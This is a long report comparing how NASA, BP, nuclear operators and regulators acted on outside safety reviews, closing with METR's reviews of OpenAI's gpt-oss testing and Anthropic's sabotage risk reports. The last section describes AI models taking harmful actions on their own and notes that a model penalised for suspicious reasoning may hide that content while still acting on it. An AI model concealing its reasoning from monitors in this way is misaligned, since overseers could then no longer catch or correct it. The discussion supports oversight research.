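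The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel disagreed strongly, writing in May 1995 that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA now had two contradictory sets of outside advice, and it followed Kraft's, which was also cheaper. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised that choice, but NASA was not refusing to listen to advisers. The panel then became less worried, and in November 1996 it reviewed the new contract and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

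After two close calls on a single shuttle flight in July 1999, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team to examine the shuttle's systems and maintenance. Its chairman, Harry McDonald, directed one of NASA's research centres, so this was at most partly an outside review. In March 2000 the team reported that cost-cutting was weakening risk management and that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. It also found that problems noticed on the shop floor were not reliably reaching senior managers. The team called the programme's culture "too insular" and wanted NASA's safety organisation to be an independent overseer again.

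NASA acted on some of this. It had already begun to accept that it had cut too many staff, and in 2000 it stopped downsizing and announced that its human space flight centres would hire several hundred people. It also formed a team to plan responses to the recommendations, including better communication, but it did not make the safety organisation independent. In 2002 another task force, supported by the RAND Corporation, again reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission.

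Expensive recommendations fared worse. In its budget request for 2002, NASA proposed spending $1.836 billion on shuttle upgrades over five years, but a year later it cut the plan to $1.220 billion because operating costs had risen. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, with few exceptions, proposed safety upgrades were deferred or not approved. NASA also asked the White House budget office for $600 million to repair decaying buildings and launch facilities. It got none of it, though Congress added $25 million for one building. NASA and the White House shared the blame, since NASA had moved money from the shuttle to the International Space Station, including $190 million in 1997, and the White House had refused to request money that NASA needed.

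When Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but managers decided the images were unnecessary. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers had settled on "no safety-of-flight issue" long before any analysis began. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

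Most of the reviews had dealt with money, staffing, communication and independence. A 1990 risk study by the engineers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck came closer to predicting the accident, identifying debris from the tank's insulation as a danger to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. But the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the edge of the wing, and nobody had predicted that sequence of events. The reviews' general warnings matched the managers' behaviour during the flight much better than they matched the physical failure.

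The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told reporters that the organisational problems were "just as important as the foam", according to Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003). The board traced NASA's insularity to the moon landings, after which many employees believed that NASA was a "perfect place" with unique knowledge of how to launch people safely. Managers trying to preserve that image "lost their ability to accept criticism" and rejected the recommendations of many outside panels, including those of the Rogers Commission.

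NASA had made many of the organisational changes that the Rogers Commission recommended, so "reject" is too strong for part of the history in the board's own chapters. NASA found it fairly easy to create offices and form teams, but much harder to give anyone outside the shuttle programme power over its money and schedule. The board also doubted that vigilance after the accident would last. Warwick, in Flight International, counted 29 recommendations from the board, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle could fly again.

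### Texas City: a survey two months before the explosion

BP acquired the Texas City refinery in its 1998 merger with Amoco. The refinery had blowdown drums, which collected liquids and gases released when pressure rose too high. Each drum vented gas into the open air through a stack. The safer design sends the gas to a flare, which burns it. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, cited Amoco over one of the refinery's drums. Amoco replied that the drum complied with industry guidance. OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement, and the company kept using such drums.

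The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot impose fines, collected the later warnings in its final report of 2007. A 2002 study linked the refinery's poor reliability to a decade of reduced spending on maintenance. A 2003 audit found the infrastructure in poor condition. In 2004 BP's internal auditors reported that many of the company's sites tolerated breaches of basic safety rules. BP had carried out or commissioned most of these studies, so it cannot have lacked the information, and it had less excuse than a company that first learns of its problems from an inspector.

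After fatal accidents in 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study its culture. Telos surveyed more than a thousand people and interviewed about a hundred. In its January 2005 report, Telos described an exceptional fear of catastrophe and said it had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real for so many hourly workers. Employees blamed accidents on production pressure, lack of time and understaffing.

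The managers discussed the results, and the site's safety plan for 2005 listed the risk that someone would be killed at the refinery within the next 12 to 18 months. But BP's executives had asked their refineries to cut their budgets by a further 25 per cent for 2005, after a similar demand in 1999. Maintenance spending at Texas City had recently risen, though the CSB found that much of the increase went on environmental requirements and on responding to breakdowns.

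On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tall distillation tower while restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. A faulty level instrument showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum and shot out of the drum's stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

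The CSB blamed organisational failings at every level of BP. It found that cost-cutting and production pressure had weakened safety, and that BP had not intervened effectively despite several years of warning signs. It also criticised OSHA for doing too few thorough, planned inspections of refineries.

BP's executives misjudged the danger partly because they relied on the personal injury rate, which was low. That rate mostly counts accidents such as falls and cut hands. A refinery can lower it by issuing better gloves, without inspecting any pipes, so a low rate is little evidence that a tower won't overflow. Engineers treat hazards such as overflows as a separate subject called process safety.

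In August 2005 the CSB urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety at its five American refineries, and BP did so. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it. The panel's January 2007 report found that BP had not made process safety a core value across those refineries, and that it sometimes failed to correct known hazards promptly or to complete the corrections. The panel was not asked to determine the causes of the Texas City explosion, so its report is best read as evidence about BP's culture generally. The panel's report and the CSB's agree on most of the subjects they both cover, including BP's misplaced trust in injury rates.

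### What each organisation did with its findings

The clearest rejection is FirstEnergy's refusal to inspect Davis-Besse by the NRC's deadline. Amoco also gave reasons for its rejection when it defended its blowdown drum, and regulators accepted both companies' arguments, at least for a time. Amoco could cite industry guidance, but FirstEnergy's case rested partly on falsehoods, and nobody outside the company had looked under the boric acid. A regulator's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a rejection was sound, unless the regulator has checked the facts for itself.

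NASA's refusal to fund its safety staff centrally looks more like disregard. Three reviews over fourteen years criticised the staff's lack of independence, and NASA made partial changes that did not fix the central defect. Shuttle upgrades and repairs are the main examples of an organisation accepting findings but not funding the work. Texas City is partly another example, because BP knew the refinery was in poor condition and still sought savings there. Judging NASA and BP by the number of recommendations they accepted would make both look better than they were.

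BP had only two months to act on Telos's findings, too little time to transform a company's culture, so it is wrong to say that BP ignored them. Managers could have moved the trailers in an afternoon, but the survey was about culture and did not include that recommendation. The longer record of audits since 2002 is much better evidence against BP.

Reviewers missed the problem most clearly at Davis-Besse. The NRC and the industry had considered the hazard in 1993 but dismissed it for a mistaken reason, and NRC inspectors later failed to see that the symptoms were related. NASA's safety panel gave the reorganised shuttle programme a favourable review three years before another team found serious erosion in its safety practices. If the Columbia accident had happened in 1997, NASA could have cited the panel's review in its defence.

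### The objection of hindsight

These inquiries all began with a failure and worked backwards. Investigators rarely study organisations that neglected a review and came to no harm, so they cannot say how often neglect leads to disaster. Suppose that 60 refineries neglect a serious finding from an outside review, and three of them later explode. Investigators will find a neglected warning behind all three explosions, although the other 57 refineries also neglected one and never exploded.

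Neglect would still be a useful sign in this example, since none of the 140 careful refineries exploded. If 190 of the 200 had neglected their findings, the three inquiries would read the same, but an observer could learn almost nothing from neglect because nearly every refinery would show it. Telling the two situations apart requires counting how many refineries neglected their findings and did not explode. The Baker panel was aware of this, and said it had no illusion that the deficiencies it found were limited to BP.

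The number of warnings is a second difficulty. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on NASA and the shuttle. With that many, somebody is likely to have criticised almost any part of the organisation that later fails. For example, Kraft's committee had warned that NASA's scattered contractors produced "ambiguous lines of communication". If NASA had rejected his advice and then lost a shuttle through confusion between two contractors, the inquiry might well have quoted the committee's warning as one that NASA ignored.

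Warnings also look clearer once the outcome is known. The board conceded that it recognised "in hindsight" how blind spots in NASA's culture had hidden the danger from foam. Managers in January 2003 had seen many shuttles return safely after foam strikes. They were wrong to treat this as proof of safety, but they did not have the evidence that the wreckage later provided.

The objection does not rule out these cases, because many of the warnings, including the assessment team's report of March 2000 and the Telos survey of January 2005, were written before the accidents. A few included numbers. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if each shuttle flight had a 98 per cent chance of success, there was an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. This was a serious forecast, though it may have been somewhat pessimistic. NASA flew 87 successful missions between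 Challenger and Columbia, and a run that long would have had about a 17 per cent chance at 98 per cent reliability.

At Davis-Besse the lining held, and the case is known only because a nozzle tipped over. An organisation can therefore come very close to disaster without appearing in the accident statistics, and some of the harmless cases missing from the inquiries may have been harmless through luck. The other Babcock & Wilcox reactors, which provide a rough comparison, also had cracked nozzles, but none had a cavity like the one at Davis-Besse. This suggests that the way the plant handled leaks and deposits mattered, though there were only a few such reactors and they differed in other ways.

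The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its submarine safety programme. Both gave technical authorities independence from managers responsible for cost and schedule. But the board picked these programmes because they had succeeded, and choosing cases for their success creates the same selection problem as choosing them for their failure. Other organisations with equally independent safety authorities may have had poor records.

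The board's best numerical comparison involved the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets before US Air Force launches. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The board credited the checks with reducing engineering errors, and they probably did help. But the military and commercial launches also differed in rockets, budgets and customers, so the figures cannot show how much of the gap independent review caused.

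## 2006 to 2026: regulators set thresholds, and researchers test the signs

After Davis-Besse, the NRC needed a way to combine its inspectors' small observations. In August 2004 its commissioners told the staff to build safety culture into the Reactor Oversight Process, the system of inspections and performance figures that the NRC has used to assess American plants since 2000. The published version of the staff's December 2005 plan aimed to detect a declining culture early. The commissioners ruled out surveys of plant employees and wanted inspectors to rely on their own observations and on information the agency already had. The NRC revised its assessment manual accordingly in June 2006.

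### How the NRC counts signs of a weak culture

The NRC's *Safety Culture Components for January 18, 2006 Public Meeting* (2006) divides safety culture into thirteen components. Nine of them belong to three "cross-cutting areas", which affect every part of a plant's work:

- Human performance covers decision-making, resources, the planning of work and the way people carry it out.
- Problem identification and resolution covers the corrective action programme, the plant's use of experience from elsewhere, and its self-assessments and independent assessments.
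- Safety-conscious work environment covers employees' willingness to raise concerns and the prevention of retaliation against those who do.

The other four components are safety policies, accountability, the management of organisational change, and continuous learning. The NRC staff thought routine inspections could not easily assess these, so inspectors would examine them only in the extra inspections that follow poor performance. This omission was significant because the NRC's continuous learning component covers whether employees compare their plant with others and are receptive to feedback, which is close to what Murley had called isolation. A plant could therefore become quite isolated before the NRC's procedures required anyone to check.

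When inspectors document a finding, they rate its importance to safety by colour: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. If the cause of the problem falls within a cross-cutting area, they also tag the finding with that area. Suppose inspectors had caught the crew in the earlier example warming the diesel generator before its test. They might rate the finding Green if the plant had a second, working generator, and tag it as human performance because of the crew's habit.

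A single Green finding leads to no extra inspection, but the NRC still counts its tag. The agency's manual *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued on 14 May 2026, sets the current rules. Twice a year, regional offices count each site's tags over the previous twelve months. A site has a "theme" if it has at least 20 findings tagged as human performance, or at least 12 tagged as problem identification and resolution. For the work environment, one finding in eighteen months is enough if the problem affected more than one person. An NRC letter warning that employees may be afraid to speak up is also enough. The low threshold makes sense because frightened employees stop supplying the evidence needed to detect other problems.

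If a site has the same theme in three consecutive assessments, the NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue", although it allows a fourth assessment for the work environment. Because consecutive counting periods overlap by six months, one bad half-year can produce two themes in a row but not three. The first and third periods do not overlap, so a site needs at least 40 human performance findings in two years before the NRC opens an issue in that area. If the issue is still open six months later, two and a half years after the first counting period began, the regional office may ask the company for an assessment of its safety culture.

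That is slow for a system that was supposed to catch decline early. The rule described in the staff's 2005 plan was quicker to take effect, because more than three findings in a year could be enough if they shared a theme and the NRC was also concerned about the company's efforts to correct the problem. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, since the current one counts findings in the same area even if they have nothing else in common.

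These counts also have limited consequences. If an issue persists after the NRC has tried everything else, its senior officials may meet the company's board of directors. But themes and cross-cutting issues do not themselves move a plant towards a shutdown, which depends on a separate table called the action matrix.

### The columns of the action matrix

The action matrix sorts plants into five columns by the colours of their inspection findings and of the performance figures they report each quarter. It is the kind of graduated response Murley recommended, with fixed thresholds between most steps.

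| Column | What puts a plant there | What happens about safety culture | Strongest response listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the company identified itself | Inspectors tag findings as usual | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Other White results | Inspectors can follow up a concern about the work environment | An extra inspection |
| 3 | One Yellow result | The company considers whether its culture contributed; the NRC may request an independent assessment if the company missed a cultural cause | A broader extra inspection |
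| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | The NRC expects a third-party assessment and makes or validates one itself | An order, up to and including shutdown |
| 5 | Performance the NRC judges unacceptable | As in column 4 | A shutdown order |

The NRC can therefore request a culture assessment starting in column 3 and order a shutdown starting in column 4. In column 5 it must order a shutdown. "Request" and "expect" are weaker than "require", but a company in column 4 that refuses an assessment is refusing an agency that can shut down its plant.

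Under the NRC's definitions, employees from a company's other plants or its headquarters can carry out an "independent" assessment, as long as they have no responsibility for the areas they examine. A "third-party" assessment must be done by people outside the company, so only this type is an outside review as this report uses the term. The NRC does not expect a third-party assessment until column 4.

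Column 5 relies more on judgement than the others. The NRC places a plant there only if it lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect public health and safety. One example it gives is a pattern in which management fails to deal effectively with earlier significant concerns and the problems recur. Habitual disregard of findings can therefore be grounds for closing a plant. The NRC generally expects a plant to have passed through column 4 first, but does not require this. The manual does not limit the agency's wider legal powers, and officials may depart from the matrix in rare cases if they record their reasons publicly.

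The matrix is strictest about when a problem counts as resolved. A finding above Green usually counts against the plant until inspectors have checked the company's response, however long that takes. If a performance figure turns White and then recovers before the inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding so that the plant can't leave the column just because the figure improved. A plant in column 4 must also complete the actions it has agreed with the NRC, and inspectors must confirm that it has done so.

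Cross-cutting issues are easier to close. The regional office may close one while the site still exceeds the threshold, if the office has gained confidence in the company's efforts. That could be sensible when a good repair programme has not yet had time to reduce the count, but it also means the office can give more weight to the company's plans than to its results.

### The relaxation of 2026

Several of these rules are new. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise the oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff proposed changes in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), and the commissioners approved the main ones in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 26 January. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) added them to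 the manual in May.

The first change is that White findings no longer count in the matrix if the company identified the problem itself, though inspectors still check the correction. This gives companies a reason to look for their own faults, and it fits Murley's view that a plant is in trouble when outsiders regularly find problems first. The staff estimated that companies had identified about 20 per cent of White findings in the previous decade, but old inspection reports did not always make clear who had found the problem. The commissioners told the staff to define a company-identified finding clearly, which seems wise because the definition may now affect whether a finding counts.

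The second change is harder to defend. Previously, three White findings in one area of performance moved a plant to column 3. Now no number of White findings can move a plant past column 2. The staff concluded that the change was unlikely to hide a decline, because no plant had reached column 3 by accumulating White findings since 2015. But the old rule may have encouraged companies to correct the first or second problem before a third occurred. The new rule is also at odds with the case for watching weak signs, which is that several modest failures can reveal what no single failure does.

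The third change simplified the tags. Inspectors used to choose from 23 detailed causes, which the NRC staff considered subjective and time-consuming, and now choose only among the three areas. They will probably agree with one another more often, but they will record less detail. Twelve findings about late repairs and twelve about ignoring other plants' experience now look the same in the count, although they suggest different weaknesses.

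Not all the commissioners thought this was the right balance. In votes published by the NRC, one wrote that a company's ability to find and fix small problems is a leading indicator that "cannot be lost in the larger ROP revision", and another thought the cross-cutting programme was still "too subjective". In its January decision, the NRC told staff to re-evaluate the thresholds for themes or find another objective method, so the figures of 20 and 12 may change. It also expected two more papers on a broader overhaul.

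The matrix may also give little early warning. The NRC staff reviewed 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. In 65 per cent of cases, the problem had become obvious on its own, or inspectors had found it while responding to events, following up company reports or checking how the plant had handled known problems. The other 35 per cent came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. Only two plants had moved to column 3 since 2016. The industry may have performed well, but an insensitive system would have produced the same low number.

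### Britain's nine warning flags

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) chose to collect weak signs without setting a number at which it would act. Sugden, an ONR inspector, describes how it derived nine "warning flags" from studies of past failures. The studies included the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the Columbia report, and two academic analyses, of 12 and 16 accidents. The ONR combined the recurring causes, then checked the flags against security failures and asked inspectors for examples from their own work.

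| Flag | What an inspector might note |
|---|---|
| Complacency and overconfidence | Managers cite good figures as proof that nothing needs to change |
| Compromised decision-making | Schedule or cost appears to come before standards |
| Relationship with the regulator | Staff argue over findings, obstruct inspections, or are too friendly |
| Deviation from standards | People walk past routine rule-breaking |
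| Impaired sharing and isolation | The organisation uses security as an excuse for not sharing |
| Poorly managed change | Managers understate a change to avoid scrutiny |
| Missed learning | Nobody looks for trends across incidents and audits |
| Inconsistent leadership | Leaders appear only after something has gone wrong |
| Lack of engagement and ownership | People blame others instead of fixing problems |

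The ONR's flags include an overly friendly relationship with the regulator as well as a hostile one, and the ONR recognises that the regulator's own behaviour affects how a company responds. It also lists, under isolation, organisations that consider themselves too different to learn from others. A few organisations really are unusual, so an inspector would have to check that claim before treating it as a sign.

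In the main pilot, about 20 inspectors covering two licensed sites used an existing monthly meeting to report what they had noticed. They produced around 30 observations a month, good and bad, for about twelve months. Many were minor, such as someone not wearing protective equipment, and no single observation was evidence of a poor culture.

After about six months, the ONR printed the observations on sticky notes and put up a wall chart for each flag. Five inspectors read every note and placed it on a chart, discussing the doubtful ones until they agreed. They then split into two groups to look for patterns within each flag, moving notes as they went, and summarised what they found. The sites had pockets of good behaviour alongside areas with more warning flags. The inspectors had no notes for some flags, and wondered whether those flags were irrelevant or their inspections were missing something.

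In a second pilot, the ONR used the flags to structure a dedicated culture inspection at one company. It told the company that the results were insights to consider, not a verdict on its safety culture. When the ONR circulated the draft guidance, industry and other regulators raised concerns about bias, questioned whether inspectors had the skills to collect such evidence, and found the tone too negative.

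The ONR can use the flags when it plans inspections, decides how much attention to give a site, conducts investigations and makes its overall judgement of whether a company is complying with the law. Sugden describes no score, threshold or automatic penalty. The ONR can send more inspectors to a site after a cluster of notes, but its enforcement policy concerns compliance and requires proportionate action, so an inspector would presumably need evidence of a breach to compel a company to act. This discretion makes the flags safer to use on weak evidence than a fixed trigger would be, but it also makes it easier for a regulator to notice a pattern and do nothing.

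Inspectors in the pilots were able to use the warning flags and found them helpful, but the pilots did not test whether sites with more flags went on to have more safety problems. The ONR also derived the flags from studies of failures, so they are open to the same hindsight objection as the accident inquiries.

### Whether culture measures predict accidents

Researchers often say that a culture measure "predicts" safety when they mean only that the two are statistically related. To show prediction in the ordinary sense, they would have to measure the culture first and count accidents afterwards. They should also allow for each organisation's earlier accident record. Otherwise, a survey taken after a bad year may only record employees' reaction to it, and if the next year is also bad, the survey will seem to have predicted what researchers could already have expected from the accident record.

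*Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) describes a questionnaire that University of Manchester researchers developed for the ONR. In its main test, 3,480 people at 15 of Britain's 17 nuclear operators answered it. Their culture scores were closely related to their own ratings of their organisation's safety performance. This is weak evidence, since someone who feels positive about an employer is likely to rate both highly.

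The researchers also asked ONR inspectors to rate each organisation's safety performance. Organisations that the inspectors rated highly scored better on all six dimensions of the questionnaire than those rated poorly. This evidence is more persuasive because the ratings and the questionnaire answers came from different people. But the inspectors were judging performance they already knew about, and with 15 organisations divided into groups, one or two unusual ones could make a large difference. The study does not report whether organisations with low scores later had more incidents. Shaw recommends using the questionnaire alongside other evidence.

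An American study came closer to testing whether safety culture predicts performance. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in US nuclear power operations*, surveyed about 2,900 people at 63 nuclear sites and compared the answers with measures of plant performance. Sites with better culture scores tended to perform better in the same period. The evidence linking the scores to later performance was more tentative.

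Studies from many industries suggest that the link between safety culture and injuries is partly due to injuries changing the culture. These studies usually measure safety climate, meaning employees' shared perceptions of how much priority safety gets. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Climate did have some predictive value, and employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable part of it. But the relationship weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which makes climate less useful as a warning years ahead.

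Even a good predictor of injuries might not predict disasters, as BP's low injury rate at Texas City showed. Most studies can't test this directly because major accidents are too rare. If each nuclear site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year, researchers who followed 63 sites for ten years would expect about 0.6 accidents. So researchers have to use more frequent events, such as unplanned shutdowns, and assume that these have similar causes.

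Antonsen (2009), in *Safety Culture Assessment*, made a rare comparison of a safety culture survey with what happened next. The 2003 survey gave a largely favourable picture of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil platform that had a dangerous gas blowout in November 2004. After the blowout, investigators described serious weaknesses in planning, risk assessment and compliance with procedures. The survey may have missed these because employees had come to regard them as normal, which is the difficulty Schein saw in using questionnaires to study unstated assumptions. The investigators knew about the blowout and were looking for weaknesses, so some of the contrast may reflect hindsight. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on a favourable survey alone, but one platform cannot show how often surveys fail.

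Experiments that try to change a culture could provide better evidence that culture affects safety. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers peer-reviewed studies of such attempts published since 2001. The most impressive attempt was at the Union Pacific Railroad, where workers observed one another and gave feedback without blame, managers learned to promote safety without disciplining people, and both groups worked on the causes of unsafe behaviour. Derailments and incidents fell by 81 per cent.

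That figure may overstate the programme's effect. The programme began after several high-profile accidents, and an organisation that acts after an unusually bad period can expect some improvement anyway. A similar programme at Amtrak, the passenger railway, failed to change the culture. Its steering committee excluded supervisors and managers, and employees were unsure who was in charge.

Beckel and colleagues also describe a trial on six Swedish building sites, three of which received training in how to run meetings to prepare for work. Employees' ratings of the safety climate fell at those three sites and rose at the others. The workers may have thought the meetings were meant to increase efficiency, though two of the three sites had also recently had layoffs and changes of management. Of two industrial plants that introduced a new incident-reporting system, only the one with strongly committed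 managers improved. Its employees reported more near misses and minor incidents, while serious injuries fell. An outsider who saw only the increase in reports could have concluded that the plant was becoming more dangerous.

The reviewers found no interventions aimed at decision-making or questioning attitude (staying alert to mistaken assumptions), two of the ten traits in the culture model they used. Both are particularly relevant to whether managers take an unwelcome finding seriously. The successful programmes make it plausible that better habits reduce accidents, but they don't show how much an outsider should infer from a particular warning sign.

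### What one sign adds, and what three add

The value of a sign depends on how much more common it is in declining organisations than in healthy ones, and on how common decline is. In an invented example, 400 of 2,000 organisations are in decline, so an observer who knows nothing else about one of them should put its chance of decline at 20 per cent. If half of the declining organisations and a quarter of the healthy ones habitually reply late to outside reviewers, the sign is twice as likely in a declining organisation as in a healthy one.

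Late replies will appear at 200 declining organisations and 400 healthy ones. An observer who notices them should raise the estimated chance that an organisation is declining from 20 per cent to 33 per cent (200 out of 600). The increase is a reason to look more closely, but two-thirds of the organisations with late replies are healthy.

Now suppose the observer finds two more signs, each also present in half of the declining organisations and a quarter of the healthy ones. If the signs are independent, so that having one makes another no more likely within either group, all three will appear together at 50 declining organisations and 25 healthy ones. The chance of decline is now 67 per cent. The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

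Odds after three signs = (20 / 80) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or two chances in three

The multiplication is only valid if the signs are independent, and signs of decline often aren't. For example, a company might lose its only employee responsible for outside relations, then start replying late to reviewers, stop attending a standards committee and miss the date for publishing a safety report. If the three signs always appear together for reasons like this, the second and third add no information, because they appear at the same 200 declining and 400 healthy organisations as the first. The chance of decline is still 33 per cent. Real signs usually overlap only in part, which would put the chance somewhere between 33 and 67 per cent.

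The NRC faces the same problem in its action matrix. It tells officials not to count both a White or worse inspection finding and a performance figure if they have the same underlying cause. Murley's list would need a similar rule because its signs of isolation overlap.

The estimate depends as much on the share of organisations assumed to be declining as on the signs. If that share were only 5 per cent, three independent signs would raise the chance of decline to about 30 per cent, not 67. Nobody has measured how much more common most of the listed signs are in declining organisations than in others. The ONR's monthly notes might help to measure this if inspectors kept them for long enough and compared them with what happened later.

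An observer also has to count the signs that are missing. Suppose someone checks an organisation for all three independent signs and finds only one. In the invented example, 150 declining organisations and 675 healthy ones would show exactly one sign, so the chance of decline is about 18 per cent, slightly lower than before the check. If a critic reported only the sign that was found, readers would think the chance was 33 per cent.

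## 2024 to mid-2026: outside reviews of AI developers begin

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023.

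Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, its president, then posted a longer answer on behalf of himself and Altman. He defended the company's record and conceded that nobody had a proven method for developing such systems. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Later that month the board created a safety and security committee, which included Altman.

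Leike had worked at OpenAI, and Altman did not dispute the charge, so it deserves some weight. But Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and he soon joined Anthropic, one of its main competitors. OpenAI's records of who used its computers could have settled part of the question, but no outside reviewer had access to them. Over the next two years, OpenAI and Anthropic began to show outsiders some internal material, and a few of the resulting reviews are detailed enough for readers to trace what happened to their findings.

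### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI cannot recall such a model or add safeguards to copies that people already have, so before the release it retrained the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in its safety policy.

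METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, was one of several outside reviewers of this experiment. According to METR (2025), OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were about how to bring out or test dangerous abilities and that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR's staff met the researchers and read an early draft of OpenAI's research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

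METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so its result could determine whether OpenAI classed a model as High. OpenAI responded by adding laboratory instructions with deliberate errors to the retraining and creating a new test of the same kind. It also separated questions the model refused from those it could not answer.

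By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine of METR's recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from the urgent recommendation to set clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists this recommendation as implemented, but METR judged it only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published any criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

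OpenAI had therefore declared a finding closed, but the reviewer disagreed. Addressing that finding would have let outsiders check the main conclusion. OpenAI may well have applied a fixed threshold, but outsiders cannot confirm without seeing it that the company did not adjust it after looking at the results.

In the model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three recommendations but does not identify which reviewer made each one. The first was to let the model attempt every test several times and keep its best answer. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything, which readers cannot check. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test to avoid leaving a large gap, and this was probably the more cautious choice. The third was to calculate how much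 gpt-oss could add to closed models by answering questions they refuse. OpenAI declined, saying that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless substitute questions used in such tests.

METR reports that OpenAI explained its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, so the company did not ignore the review. OpenAI also carried out five of the six urgent recommendations on a short timetable. METR checked this by reading the published paper and does not describe repeating any of the experiments.

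METR's statement came out on 23 October, eleven weeks after people began downloading the model. METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. METR said its conclusions had not changed. The edit still matters because comparing drafts is one of the few ways readers can see what a review changed.

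### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given METR broader access. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, which it defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report, and METR reviewed two more of the company's risk assessments in the first half of 2026.

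| Review | What METR could see | Recommendations | Change in METR's list of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one employee interview | 8 | From 23 issues to 12 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | 9 | Nine removed after revisions |
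| Risks from automated research, May 2026 | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | 4 | Two removed in expectation of revisions |

METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but it often disagreed with the reasoning. In the pilot, it sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for suspicious content in its written reasoning, the notes it produces while working out an answer. People and software read these notes to catch misbehaviour, and a penalised model may learn to leave out the suspicious content while still acting on it.

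Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked for details, and Anthropic then investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem.

This is the best evidence in any of these reviews that an outsider's question improved a company's knowledge of its own models. METR still depended on Anthropic to look again and report honestly. It tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

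The shrinking lists of issues are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. Most of the issues concerned how Anthropic had argued or presented its case, so the company could often resolve them by rewriting the report, without changing its safeguards. METR's recommendations mostly called for new experiments or stronger safeguards, which take longer, and METR did not count in its reviews how many of them Anthropic adopted.

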